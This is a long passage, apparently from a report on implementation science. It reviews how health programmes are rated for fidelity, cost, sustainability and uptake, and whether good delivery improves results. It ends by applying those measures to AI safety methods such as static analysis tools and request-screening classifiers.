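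Some checklists rate a whole programme instead of single sessions. A well-known example is the Supported Employment Fidelity Scale, which rates programmes that help people with severe mental illness to find ordinary paid jobs quickly and support them once they are working. Assessors interview staff and read records, then rate 15 features of the programme from 1 to 5, including how many clients each employment specialist has, how soon the job search begins, and whether the programme turns people away as unready for work. The total ranges from 15 to 75. A programme that scores 66 or more counts as good supported employment, while one that scores 55 or less does not count as supported employment.

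A programme with top marks on 13 features and the lowest mark on the other two scores 67 in total, which is in the good band. But if those two features are a quick job search and open admission, clients are missing much of what defines the method. The 15 separate ratings are therefore more useful than the total for explaining a disappointing result.

### What a cost figure leaves out

In the ten clinics, the questionnaire cost £43,200 for 2,400 patients, or £18 each. Suppose that total included the trainer's fee but left out the clinicians' time in training. Two hours for each of 100 clinicians, at £40 an hour, would add £8,000 and raise the cost to just over £21 per patient. Managers' meetings before the launch are just as easy to overlook, as is any money spent on a clinic that prepared for the questionnaire and then declined it.

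The measured cost also depends on who is paying. If a research grant covers the coordinator's salary, the clinics may truthfully report that the coordinator cost them nothing, but the next ten clinics, without a grant, would have to pay the salary themselves. Shepherd and colleagues note that the StaRI guidelines, a set of reporting standards for implementation studies, recommend separating the cost of the implementation process from the cost of the intervention when researchers design the study. Separating them afterwards is hard, because a payroll record shows that a nurse worked on Tuesday but not whether she was delivering the intervention or learning to deliver it.

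Cost of Implementing New Strategies (COINS), the costing companion to the SIC, attaches staff hours and fees to the activities in each stage. An evaluator can then see how much a site spent before it treated its first patient, or before it dropped out without treating any. The method relies on people to log or remember their hours, and they are likely to forget short phone calls and informal help from colleagues.

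### Still in use, or likely to last?

The Program Sustainability Assessment Tool (PSAT), one of the two best-known short instruments for measuring sustainability, has 40 statements in eight areas, such as funding stability, partnerships and strategic planning. Staff rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the evaluator averages the ratings for each area. A high score means that staff consider the programme well placed to continue. The score is a forecast, so a programme with excellent partnerships can still close if its funder changes priorities.

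The Provider REport of Sustainment Scale (PRESS) measures current use of a practice. Providers rate three statements from 0 to 4: the practice is a routine part of their work, staff use it as much as possible when appropriate, and staff keep using it when circumstances change. The scale takes about a minute to complete, so it is practical to repeat every year. However, it relies on self-report and excludes anyone who left because the programme was collapsing.

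Records avoid both problems if somebody keeps them for long enough. Researchers followed the Friendship Bench, a depression programme in Zimbabwe, for up to eight years after its pilot ended, according to the review of depression programmes in poorer countries. In *Digital health solutions for caregivers of children experiencing acute pain*, Dol, Chambers and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler check, which was whether links to the tools still worked. They reviewed 33 publications about videos, websites and other digital tools that teach parents how to ease a child's pain. Of the 23 publications with links to publicly available tools, five had links that no longer worked in June 2025. A working link doesn't show that any parent watches the video, and a broken one may only mean that the video has moved. But this check takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the programme.

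### How many instruments are sound?

Lewis and colleagues found 104 instruments for measuring implementation outcomes in mental health care, and an update published in 2020 found 150 in behavioural health care, of which 102 were suitable for rating. *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings* (Khadjesari, Boufkhed and colleagues, 2020) identified 55.

| Outcome | Mental health, 2015 | Behavioural health, 2020 | Physical health care, 2020 |
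|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 50 | 32 | 33 |
| Adoption | 19 | 26 | 4 |
| Appropriateness | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Fidelity | 0 | 18 | Not searched |
| Cost | 8 | 31 | 0 |
| Penetration | 4 | 23 | 4 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 14 | 3 |

The table is a poor guide to progress. The number of acceptability instruments fell between the first two reviews, so the reviewers must have applied different rules about what to include. The counts in the middle column add up to 168, so some measures appear under more than one outcome. The zero for fidelity is also misleading, because Lewis and colleagues left out checklists for particular treatments and looked only for instruments that would work with any treatment or that assessed the implementation effort itself. They thought fidelity might have the most instruments of any outcome, and perhaps the best, because researchers running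 treatment trials had been developing them for decades.

Lewis and colleagues found only about 14% of the instruments through database searches, and most of the rest by emailing researchers and reading newsletters. Many of these instruments were unfinished or had been used in only one study. Developers who declined to share an instrument often did so because they didn't consider it good enough.

The reviewers scored each instrument from 0 to 4 on six criteria, including reliability, length and how well its scores predict later results. The median total was 8 out of 24. Only one of the 104 instruments had evidence on all six criteria, and 82% had no evidence on prediction. No cost instrument had evidence on reliability, but this is a limitation of the criteria more than of the instruments. Internal consistency is irrelevant to costs, because a clinic's spending on training need not correlate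 with its spending on software.

Instruments for physical health care were no better. Khadjesari and colleagues reviewed 55 instruments, some of which came in several versions, and rated 65 scales in total. Thirteen of these scales measured adoption, penetration or sustainability. Only one of the 13, the Scaling Integrated Care in Context tool (SCIROCCO), was rated "good" for the quality of both its reliability and its validity testing. It has 12 items, and the reviewers classed it under penetration. On their separate 22-point checklist of statistical quality, no scale for any outcome scored above 9. The four-item feasibility scale's 8 points were therefore high by comparison, since only one scale scored higher.

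The ratings are severe partly because, under the COSMIN standards, the weakest test of a scale's validity determines its whole validity grade. Khadjesari and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises researchers who test more properties. For example, a developer who does two excellent tests and a poor third one gets a lower grade than a developer who does only the two excellent tests.

The Levels of Institutionalization Scales, which assess how far a health programme has become part of an organisation, received very different ratings in two reviews. Lewis and colleagues classified them as a measure of penetration and gave them 19.5 out of 24, the highest total in their review. Khadjesari and colleagues later classified them as a measure of sustainability and graded both their reliability and their validity testing "poor". The two teams used different criteria, and while Lewis and colleagues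 gathered all the publications they could find about each instrument, Khadjesari and colleagues based their grades for the scales on one study from 1998. A researcher choosing an instrument therefore needs to check what the reviewers rated as well as the grade.

Some of these instruments may measure perceptions or intentions rather than use. The highest-rated adoption instrument in the 2015 review came from a study of people's perceptions of adopting information technology. In the 2020 review of physical health care, two of the four adoption instruments asked about intentions, one to use condoms and the other to use an electronic charting system. Khadjesari and colleagues recommend counting intention to use as acceptability or appropriateness. This would break with the 2011 definition of adoption, which includes intention, but it would stop a project from reporting high adoption before anyone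 has used the method.

### Home-made surveys and missing costs

The reviewers' advice to reuse existing instruments has had limited effect. Of the 33 publications on children's pain, 28 reported at least one implementation outcome. Dol and colleagues found no common standardised tool among them, and most relied on surveys written for the study. Adoption could mean either that parents had changed what they did or that they expected to change it. Some researchers measured fidelity by how long a video had played, but it could have played without the parent in the room.

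Software records are an alternative for digital programmes. *Implementation of electronic prospective surveillance models in cancer care* reviewed 46 studies of systems through which cancer patients report their symptoms. Half of the studies used data from the system itself, and 57% used surveys. Software records cover every user and need no extra work from staff, but they omit patients who never logged in, so researchers still need a separate list of eligible patients to calculate penetration.

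Studies often leave out cost, however researchers collect their data. None of the 28 publications on children's pain reported it. Lorente-Català, Díaz-García and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Evidence-Based Psychological Treatments to Address Depressive Disorders*, found it in four of 31 studies, and the cancer review found it in four of 46. None of the studies in *Implementation strategies and outcomes for occupational therapy in adult stroke rehabilitation* included it. The review of osteoarthritis programmes in Asia lists eight outcomes that it attributes to the 2011 framework, but has adherence in place of cost. One likely reason is that researchers can ask people at the end of a project whether they liked it, but can't work out how many hours it took if nobody logged them.

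### Eight criteria for one hospital trial

Shepherd and colleagues worked out how to measure all eight outcomes before collecting data for ADAPT, a trial in 12 Australian cancer services with about 2,000 patients. All the services introduced the same clinical pathway for anxiety and depression. Patients answer screening questions online, staff talk to those who may need help, and the pathway assigns each patient to one of five steps of care based on how severe their symptoms are.

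The trial compared two packages of implementation strategies over 12 months. Services with the core package got training, posters, local champions, technical support and monthly written reports. Services with the enhanced package also got newsletters, refresher training, monthly calls to the champions, and discussions of their results.

| Outcome | What the trial team planned to assess | Main sources | Months after launch |
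|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether staff find the pathway and the support agreeable | Questionnaire | 0, 6, 12 |
| Adoption | Whether services, staff and patients intend to use the pathway and its resources, and do so | Questionnaire, interviews, contact log | 0, 6, 12 |
| Appropriateness | Whether staff think the pathway fits their setting, role and patients | Questionnaire, interviews | 0, 6, 12 |
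| Feasibility | Whether each service can manage it with its own resources | Contact log, staffing profile, questionnaire, interviews | 0, 6, 12 |
| Fidelity | Whether each service gets the support package it was assigned | Contact log, checklist, portal data | 6, 12, 15 |
| Implementation cost | What the pathway, resources and strategies cost in each service | Contact log, government health spending data | 15 |
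| Penetration | How far services and their referral networks use the pathway, resources and strategies | Portal data, checklist, online training records | 6, 12 |
| Sustainability | Whether use continues after the trial | Portal data, checklist, online training records | 15 |

The researchers planned to measure adherence to the pathway as their main outcome, using data recorded by the online portal. For every screening, they would calculate the percentage of recommended actions that staff carried out. They would count a service as adherent if at least 70% of its patients received at least 70% of the key components, such as screening, a follow-up conversation, referral and repeat screening.

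The pass mark is easy to explain to a hospital manager, but it can pass one service and fail another that delivers more of the recommended care. Suppose every patient needs the same number of components. A service that gives 70% of its patients exactly 70% of the components, and the rest nothing, passes with 49% of the recommended care delivered, but one that gives 69% of its patients every component, and the rest slightly less than 70% of them, fails with about 90% delivered. Shepherd and colleagues kept the percentage as well as the pass mark, which prevents this problem from distorting the main comparison.

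The researchers also used the adherence figure to measure both adoption of the pathway and fidelity to it. If a service scored 30%, the figure alone wouldn't show whether a few staff used the pathway properly or everyone used it badly. The researchers could probably distinguish the two cases if they also used the portal data to count how many staff had screened at least one patient.

The fidelity entry in the table concerns the support, which matters because the trial compares two support packages. If the enhanced services missed their monthly calls, the two groups would have received nearly the same support, and a null result would be weak evidence about whether extra support works. The team therefore logged every contact with a service, noting whether it was planned, how long it took and which strategy it belonged to. The log also supplied much of the cost data. Shepherd and colleagues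 also decided which parts services could change. For example, hospitals could adapt the content of the awareness campaign and the timing of training, so a redesigned poster wouldn't count as poor fidelity, but they couldn't change the patient information.

For the questionnaire, the team chose two existing instruments, one on an organisation's readiness for change and one from a project to prevent hand eczema in health workers, and wrote 13 questions of its own to fill the gaps. Of the eight questions assigned to appropriateness, seven also counted towards another outcome, five of them towards acceptability. Scores for appropriateness and acceptability would therefore tend to rise and fall together whatever staff thought. For penetration, the staff survey measured awareness of the posters, newsletters and reports, but staff could be aware of these without screening anyone.

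Shepherd and colleagues checked sustainability only three months after the supported year ended. They wrote that at least another 12 months of portal data would be better, and that within the trial they could only predict sustainability from how much the services had used the pathway during the supported year.

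## Do better implementation outcomes lead to better results?

Measuring implementation outcomes can mean logging every contact with a dozen cancer services for a year. That much work is worthwhile only if these outcomes affect something people care about for its own sake, such as safe treatment or recovery from depression. At the extremes they obviously do, because a drug can't help a patient who never takes it. It is less clear whether a clinic that already delivers 60% of a programme would help its patients much more by delivering 80%, or whether it matters that the staff like the programme.

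### What researchers studied in ten years

In 2011, Proctor's working group asked other researchers to test these links. To see how many had done so, Proctor and colleagues traced the papers that cited the 2011 article up to October 2020. They screened 1,346 abstracts and kept the 400 papers that measured at least one implementation outcome:

| Outcome | Share of the 400 papers that examined it | Share of those papers that related it to client outcomes |
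|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 52.1% | 3.3% |
| Fidelity | 39.3% | 10.2% |
| Feasibility | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Adoption | 26.5% | 1.9% |
| Appropriateness | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Penetration | 16.0% | 7.8% |
| Sustainability | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| Implementation cost | 7.8% | 0% |

Of the 400 papers, 22 related an implementation outcome to client outcomes, and some appear in more than one row. Acceptability was studied most often, in 210 papers, but only about seven of those examined whether clients did better where people found the intervention more acceptable.

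Service outcomes received no more attention. Proctor and colleagues found 22 links between an implementation outcome and a service outcome, 15 of which were with effectiveness. None involved safety or equity, so these papers can't show whether, for example, closer adherence to a protocol leads to fewer injuries from treatment.

Only 21 papers related implementation outcomes to one another. Three examined acceptability together with adoption, but none examined acceptability together with penetration or sustainability, so these papers hardly tested whether people keep using what they like. None of the 21 related cost to another outcome.

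Two-thirds of the papers were observational (the researchers recorded what happened without changing anything), and about a fifth were experiments. Most papers only described implementation outcomes, for example by reporting that four in five nurses approved of a new form. Only 56 papers (14%) examined how the outcomes related to an implementation strategy. Proctor and colleagues concluded that the field still didn't know how to achieve good implementation outcomes. A health service might want that knowledge to raise a penetration rate of 30%, for example.

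The review counts studies without pooling their results, so it doesn't show whether better implementation improved health in the 22 papers that examined this question. Its search also missed studies that didn't cite the 2011 article, including many by researchers who use the rival framework RE-AIM or work in related fields, and all studies from before the list of eight existed. The earlier studies are an important omission because researchers who study prevention programmes for young people had been relating delivery to results since the 1970s.

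### Programmes that staff delivered well

*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) reviewed evidence on 542 programmes for children and adolescents, with aims such as preventing drug use, reducing bullying and improving health. Five meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 483 of the programmes. Researchers in this field usually express a programme's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. The average participant does better than about 57% of the comparison group if the effect is 0.18, and better than about 52% if it is 0.06.

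| Programmes | Number | What the analysts compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 59 | Programmes that monitored implementation and those that reported no monitoring | Effects of 0.18 and 0.06 |
| Whole-school anti-bullying | 14 | The same | Effects twice as large with monitoring |
| Drug prevention | 143 | Well and poorly implemented programmes | Effects larger by 0.34 with good implementation |
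| Preventing aggression at school | 221 | Implementation and other possible influences on results | Implementation came second, after pupils' initial risk |
| Drug prevention (unpublished evaluations) | 46 | Actual results and a projection for better delivery | Effect rose from 0.02 to 0.24 |

Durlak and DuPre describe the last result as a twelvefold improvement, which makes it sound more impressive than it is. The starting effect of 0.02 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and almost any gain is a large multiple of a number that small. The analysts also assumed that the comparison groups had received no other drug prevention, so part of the projected gain is unrelated to delivery. And they based the projection on factors that had shown some of the strongest links to results in the same 46 programmes, which tends to exaggerate the importance of those factors. The projected effect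 of 0.24 is best read as a rough upper estimate.

The mentoring and anti-bullying results have a different weakness, because they are based on whether programmes monitored implementation, which doesn't show that they implemented well. A programme might monitor its mentors closely and find that half of them never turn up.

The other 59 studies measured delivery itself. In 45 of them (76%), better delivery went with better results on at least half of the outcomes examined. This count is generous, since a study that found a link for 20 of its 40 outcomes counts the same as one that found a link for every outcome. Among the other 14 studies, one found a link for 9 of 91 outcomes and another for 1 of 14, which is close to what chance would produce. But Durlak and DuPre point out that in eight of the 14, delivery may have varied too little to reveal a link. If every teacher covers nine of the ten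 lessons, comparing teachers can't show whether covering more lessons improves results.

Whether studies found a link between delivery and results also depended on who rated the delivery. In one drug-prevention study, observers' ratings were linked to all three outcomes, while providers' ratings of their own delivery were linked to none. In a health-promotion study, observers' ratings were linked to two of three outcomes, and self-reports were again linked to none. Few researchers have made this comparison, but these results suggest that studies based only on self-report may miss a real link between delivery and results.

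Programmes did not need perfect delivery to work. Durlak and DuPre found that programmes often had positive results with implementation levels around 60%, that few exceeded 80%, and that no study had documented 100% for all providers. Implementation often differed by 20 to 40% between providers or sites in the same study, and the largest difference was 87%, so an average of 60% could include some providers who delivered almost nothing.

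Nearly all of this evidence concerns fidelity and dose (how much of the programme participants received). Of the 59 studies, 37 measured fidelity and 29 measured dose, while only a few looked at quality of delivery, reach or adaptation. The studies support the view that delivering a programme properly matters, but they provide no evidence that a programme works better because staff find it appropriate or because it costs less to introduce.

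Evidence from other reviews is mixed. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* cites a meta-analysis of programmes that teach social and emotional skills. Children in the better-implemented programmes had greater academic gains and larger reductions in conduct problems and distress. But *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* (2018) found no such pattern in programmes meant to reduce suspensions and expulsions. The average effect was 0.29 in studies that reported training staff beforehand and 0.34 in those that didn't mention training, a difference that chance could easily explain. Studies that reported monitoring the programme did no better than the rest, with an average effect of only 0.20.

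That null result is weak evidence against the importance of delivery, because researchers may have trained staff without reporting it, and trained staff may still deliver a programme badly. But the mentoring and anti-bullying comparisons also relied on what studies happened to report, so anyone who dismisses the exclusion result for this reason would have to give those two little weight as well.

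### Why good delivery and good results go together

Suppose that the eight-session therapy for depression has no effect. Twenty well-staffed clinics deliver 80% of the sessions, and 50% of their patients recover because of the passage of time and unhurried nurses. Another twenty clinics, which are short of staff, deliver 40% of the sessions, and 30% of their patients recover. An evaluator who compares the two groups will find that recovery is 20 percentage points higher where staff deliver twice as much therapy. But if managers then coach the short-staffed clinics until they also deliver 80% of the sessions, recovery there will stay at 30%.

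Evidence in the second half of Durlak and DuPre's review makes this concern realistic. They conclude that an organisation's features affect how well it delivers a programme, and cite, for example, research in which a community's readiness predicted how well it carried out tobacco control for young people. A well-led school with a stable staff might deliver an anti-bullying programme more completely and also have less bullying for other reasons.

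Three of the 59 studies measured whether providers changed the programme, and in all three, changes were associated with better results. These studies also measured fidelity, and their overall results were positive. Perhaps fidelity and adaptation both help, if providers keep the essential parts and adjust the rest. But skilled teachers may also be more likely to follow a programme closely and to change it sensibly, and their pupils might have done well with any programme.

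The 4Rs paper mentions a school mental health programme in which children in schools with high implementation were academically ahead of those in schools with low implementation by the equivalent of six months of schooling. The programme may not have caused the whole difference, because schools that carry out a mental health programme thoroughly may also teach reading well.

Results can also affect delivery. Patients may keep coming because they have started to feel better. Therapists may also give extra sessions to the patients who are most ill, which would make a useful therapy look harmful.

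*The “Haves, Have Some, and Have Nots”* describes a trial that shows how hard it is to interpret participation. The Multi-Site Violence Prevention Project, which involved 37 school districts, offered a programme to the families of young people who were at high risk of aggression and influential among their peers. The researchers found no effect when they compared the groups as assigned, but when they accounted for how much families had participated, they found effects on aggression and on how much the young people valued education.

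This could mean the programme worked for families who attended. But dividing a null result by the difference in use doesn't make it positive, so the later finding must depend partly on some other comparison or assumption about who attended. Parents who come to every meeting probably differ from parents who come to none. Like the heart patients who took their placebo capsules faithfully, some of the families who attended might have done better than the others even without the programme.

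### The missing failures

The published record may also be unrepresentative. Ohlsen, Søfteland and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid response systems, antibiotic stewardship and medication reconciliation*, reviewed 159 studies of how health services introduced three safety practices: emergency teams for patients who suddenly get worse, programmes to improve antibiotic prescribing, and checks that a patient's list of medicines is correct when they move between services. Only three studies explicitly reported that implementation had failed.

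This success rate is hard to believe, because other research often finds that such practices fail to take hold. Ohlsen and colleagues suspect that researchers publish their successes selectively. They also suggest that services taking part in research have more money and expertise than others, in which case the successes may be real but unusual. Success may also have been easy to claim, because the studies rarely stated in advance what would count as success.

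Ohlsen and colleagues couldn't work out which activities had led to success because they had almost no failures for comparison. If 78% of studies used education and nearly all studies reported improvement, education might have been essential or might have had no effect.

More than half of the studies (57%) used a measure that Ohlsen and colleagues call a proxy for fidelity, such as the number of cardiac arrests or the amount of antibiotics used. One would expect these figures to change if staff followed the practice, and collecting them costs less than observing staff, so they are a tempting substitute. But a researcher who takes a fall in cardiac arrests as proof of good implementation can't use the same figures to show that good implementation prevents cardiac arrests. Proctor's working group objected to this kind of inference in 2011.

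Selective reporting may also affect the link between delivery and results. Durlak and DuPre cite a review of 162 prevention studies, of which 39 described any steps to document implementation and only 13 tested whether implementation affected outcomes. Researchers may be more likely to run that test when the main result disappoints them, and to publish it when it offers an explanation. If so, a link exists less often than the 45 positive studies out of 59 suggest. The evaluations of the 46 drug-prevention programmes, whose average effect was close to zero, were unpublished.

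### Changing delivery at random

The best way around these problems is to change delivery on purpose. Researchers can randomly assign some clinics to receive coaching, then compare fidelity and patients' health between clinics with and without it. Random assignment spreads the well-run clinics across both groups. If coaching raises fidelity and patients also do better, that is good evidence that fidelity helps, as long as the coaching didn't benefit patients in some other way, such as by improving staff morale.

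Such trials are uncommon. Of the 400 papers in the 2023 review, 56 examined implementation strategies, and 24 of those were experiments. Most of the 56 did not measure clients' health, and at most 22 of the 400 related implementation to it. In *The application of implementation science methods in correctional health intervention research* (2023), only 6 of 24 studies evaluated a strategy. Results have also been modest in some areas. Proctor and colleagues mention a review of stroke rehabilitation in which fewer than half of the studies found that the strategies had achieved the desired implementation outcomes.

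The editors Wilson, Aarons and colleagues (2024) write in *Revisiting the scope and expectations of Implementation Science and Implementation Science Communications* that the two journals give priority to direct comparisons of strategies but rarely receive any. They also ask authors to explain which causes a strategy is supposed to influence and how that would lead to the intended outcome.

Some recent studies come closer to testing such a chain. The first Penda trial in Nairobi compared the AI tool's effect before and after coaching, but it had no randomly chosen group that went uncoached. *Implementation of a parent training intervention (SPARCK)*, a 2024 plan for a trial in Norwegian municipalities, proposes to measure fidelity, acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility alongside clinical outcomes and to separate their contributions. This should be more informative than surveying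 whether staff like the training.

*Opportunities to Improve the Implementation of Relational Health Interventions* (2026) looked at randomised trials of programmes that support relationships between children and their families. Only 21 of the studies gave serious attention to both implementation outcomes and the relationships. Most studies still reported implementation separately from the programme's impact, mentioned it only in the discussion or left it out, and all used measures devised for the individual study. Reporting fidelity separately from children's progress leaves the link between them unexamined, even though the trial has collected the data to examine it.

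### Are opinions outcomes or causes?

In 2022, Damschroder and colleagues reclassified three of the eight outcomes (acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility) as antecedent assessments, on the grounds that they are causes of use and not outcomes. For example, clinicians who think a questionnaire is a poor fit for their patients may never hand it out. On this view, their opinion is one reason for low adoption, and a project that reports only favourable opinions hasn't yet achieved an outcome.

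Other researchers use the terms less consistently. *Determination of Markers of Successful Implementation of Mental Health Apps* (2022) advises researchers to report "implementation outcomes", but in the next sentence calls acceptability, feasibility, appropriateness and cost "determinants", which means causes. The Norwegian protocol follows Damschroder and colleagues in treating the three opinions as predictors, but it also treats fidelity as a predictor, which is odd because fidelity describes what staff have already delivered.

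Proctor and colleagues defend testing implementation strategies by their effect on acceptability and feasibility, because researchers need to learn how to improve both. A training course or a shorter form can change what clinicians think of an intervention, and that change is a result of the implementation effort. A rating taken six months after launch can also be a result of using the intervention, which is unlikely for a rating taken before launch.

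The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Proctor and colleagues hypothesize that adoption depends on feasibility and appropriateness, so they too regard these opinions as causes of use. Anything in the middle of a causal chain is both an effect and a cause. Calling acceptability an outcome is harmless if the researcher also reports when people gave their ratings and then measures use.

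Neither side yet has evidence that opinions of a method make much difference. Researchers don't yet know whether the three standard scales predict adoption, and the closest test so far found no link. If further studies also find none, opinions will be a poor substitute for measuring use, whatever researchers call them.

The label matters most when a researcher chooses a trial's primary outcome. Writing in *Implementation Science* and *Implementation Science Communications*, Wensing, Sales and colleagues (2021) said the two journals were most interested in observable aspects of care and of providers' behaviour, such as adoption, fidelity, penetration and sustainability. The journals were less interested in perceptions, such as acceptability, as primary outcomes, but would consider them in studies of how an implementation effort unfolded. They were also unlikely to consider studies with only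 self-reported outcomes. The 2024 editorial keeps both the preference for observable outcomes and the warning about self-reports.

This preference is sensible, though it may push researchers towards measuring whatever computer systems record. *Implementation Science* received more than 800 submissions a year in 2021 and published about 120 papers, so its editors have some influence over what researchers measure. The preference also departs from the field's habit of studying acceptability more than any other outcome.

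### Is wider use enough?

A second objection is that implementation outcomes have no value as a trial's *endpoint*, or final result, unless clients also benefit. Proctor and colleagues report a debate over this but don't name any sceptics. They concede that the field "has yet to empirically demonstrate" its value for improving health and health care, but they defend using implementation outcomes as endpoints while researchers are still learning which strategies work.

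Wolfenden, Foy and colleagues (2021) offer a stronger defence in *Designing and undertaking randomised implementation trials*. They describe a trial that would test whether auditing clinicians and giving them feedback leads them to provide nicotine replacement therapy to more heart patients. If earlier trials have shown that the therapy helps people stop smoking, this trial only needs to find out whether more patients get it.

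Proctor and colleagues cite the same guide, by Wolfenden and colleagues, as a source of doubts about testing implementation outcomes as a trial's dependent variables, the things a trial tries to change. This is a little surprising, because the guide defines an implementation trial as a test of how strategies affect implementation outcomes. However, it defines those outcomes as measures of the process or quality of care, which mostly excludes opinions.

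Researchers also have a practical reason to measure only use, because detecting a change in health can take far more people. Suppose a preventive method halves a 10% risk of illness, and coaching raises its use from 50% to 70% of the people offered it. The share who fall ill then drops from 7.5% to 6.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, a simple trial needs about 90 people in each group if it measures use and about 10,200 if it measures illness. Trials that randomise whole clinics need more people in both cases. A rule that every trial must demonstrate better health would therefore prevent most tests of coaching, reminders and training.

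The defence depends on how strong the evidence is that the method works. Wolfenden and colleagues want that evidence to come from a systematic review of trials if possible, and Wensing and colleagues consider an intervention with a single supporting study a borderline case for their journals. A method that worked in the original trials may still not work in a different setting or when staff deliver a weaker version of it.

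Reported use can also mislead. Ontario's surgical checklists would have looked highly successful from the hospitals' own reports of use, but complications hardly changed. Use is therefore a reasonable endpoint when good trials in similar settings have shown that the method works and someone other than the user has checked that people are using it. If either condition is missing, researchers also need to measure patient outcomes.

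Hybrid trials offer a compromise, and Wolfenden and colleagues distinguish three types. A type I trial mainly tests the treatment and gathers some information on implementation, a type II trial tests both the treatment and a strategy for implementing it, and a type III trial mainly tests the strategy while recording patients' health as a secondary result. They warn that the first two may add less to knowledge about implementation, because researchers may compromise the test of the strategy to protect the test of the treatment. A type III trial with a few hundred patients would be too small to confirm a one-point fall in illness, but it could still reveal a large, unexpected harm.

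## What would the eight outcomes mean for an AI safety method?

Most of the evidence so far comes from health care and prevention programmes, in which people deliver the intervention. An AI safety method is usually software, which runs the same way every time and needs no one to deliver it. Even so, a method that works in tests may not work in practice, as engineers at Facebook learned from a program that looks for bugs.

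### Bug reports that programmers ignored

Infer is a *static analysis* tool, which looks for bugs in a program's source code without running the program. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by engineers who worked on the company's analysis tools, describes how they at first ran Infer every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. They went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers thought fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms, but the programmers fixed almost none of the issues.

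The engineers then ran Infer whenever a programmer submitted a change for colleagues to review, and posted its findings as comments on that change. The *fix rate*, the share of reported issues that programmers resolved, rose to over 70%. The analysis and its rate of false alarms did not change. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a talk by Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's developers, dates this lesson to 2014.

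The programmers' reasons for leaving bugs unfixed had to do with when the reports arrived and who received them, though anyone who knew only the first fix rate might have concluded that Infer couldn't find bugs worth fixing. It takes time to stop working on one problem and recall the details of another, whereas during a review programmers already have the code in mind. A nightly list can also reach the wrong person, since whoever wrote the faulty code may have left the company. In an earlier paper, *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues called it a "social challenge" to get programmers to react to the reports. They started with a few kinds of bugs that were known to cause crashes, so that programmers would learn to trust the tool.

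Some of the rise at Facebook may be due to more important bugs, not better timing. During reviews, Infer normally reported only the issues that a change had introduced, while the nightly list also covered old code. Bugs in old code may matter less, because testing may already have removed the serious ones. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, report a survey in which programmers considered 74% of the issues flagged in new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in existing code. But even if only 21% of the issues on Facebook's nightly list were real problems, that would have been four to six issues, and programmers fixed hardly any.

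The fix rate also varied from the 70% figure. It was about 50% for a later analysis of a harder type of bug, and Facebook reported around 80% over some months in an engineering post. All these figures come from the company that built Infer.

Google's experience shows that good timing isn't enough. In 2006, its engineers put the results of FindBugs, another static analysis tool, on a dashboard that programmers seldom opened. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings, reviewing 3,954 of 9,473 and fixing 640. Google then showed the warnings during code review, but stopped in 2011 when it replaced its review software. Programmers had lost confidence in the warnings, and because they could customise the tool, they saw different results.

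Google later succeeded with a new system for code review, in which each check had to keep its *effective false positives* below 10%. Sadowski and colleagues define an effective false positive as an issue on which programmers take no positive action, even if the bug is real. The rule is practical for people who maintain a tool, but it merges intervention failure with implementation failure, because a correct warning that nobody understood counts the same as a wrong one.

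Facebook's engineers tracked the *action rate*, which is the share of reports that led somebody to act, and the number of *missed bugs*, which are bugs that a tool should have reported but that were found some other way. For Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security flaws, the action rate was about 80%, and the engineers knew of about 11 missed bugs. A low action rate with few missed bugs would suggest that the tool finds what it should but that people either distrust its reports or get them at the wrong time.

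### Translating the terms

*Measuring the Implementation of Behavioral Intervention Technologies* (Hermes, Lyon and colleagues, 2019) already adapts the eight outcomes to software that helps people change their behaviour or mood through websites, apps and wearable devices. It cites a large British trial in which people used online programmes for depression much less than recommended and did not benefit from them. A later trial added telephone support, and outcomes improved.

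*What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026) applies implementation outcomes to AI tools that analyse medical images, where the AI tool is the intervention. In AI safety, the intervention is the safety method, such as a classifier that screens requests, and the AI model is part of the setting, much as the clinic was for the depression questionnaire.

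The adopter is a company or one of its engineering teams. The eligible cases are models for a training procedure, which changes a whole model, and requests for a classifier, which acts on each request. Implementation strategies could include free code, technical help or a law requiring the method. A benchmark result is evidence of efficacy. The closest thing to a service outcome is how often a product gives harmful answers in ordinary use, and the closest to a client outcome is how much harm people suffer, for example from fraud.

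Each of the eight outcomes then needs something that an evaluator can count, and a denominator:

| Outcome | Indicator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Harmless requests that the method refuses | All harmless requests that it screens |
| Adoption | Companies that have used it in at least one product by a stated date | Companies with a product it is meant for |
| Appropriateness | Product teams that think it addresses a risk their product has | Product teams asked |
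| Feasibility | Products on which it runs fast enough for normal use | Products on which engineers tried it |
| Fidelity | Published components and settings kept in the deployed version | Components and settings that the publication specifies |
| Implementation cost | Extra computing, with engineers' hours listed separately | Computing that the product needs without it |
| Penetration | Requests that it screens | All requests to the products it is meant for |
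| Sustainability | Products that still use it after their next change of model | Products that used it before the change |

Developers already measure some of these outcomes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that classifiers built by the AI company Anthropic refused an extra 0.38% of the company's real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing.

Acceptability has the least direct indicator, the number of wrong refusals. Wrong refusals annoy people, but counting them doesn't show how annoyed people are or whether they would accept the refusals for the sake of safety. The share of business customers who ask for an exemption would measure opinion more directly. It also matters whose opinion an evaluator collects. Patients who dislike a treatment are a problem for a clinic, but a classifier is meant to frustrate people who want help with a poison, so their dislike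 doesn't count against it.

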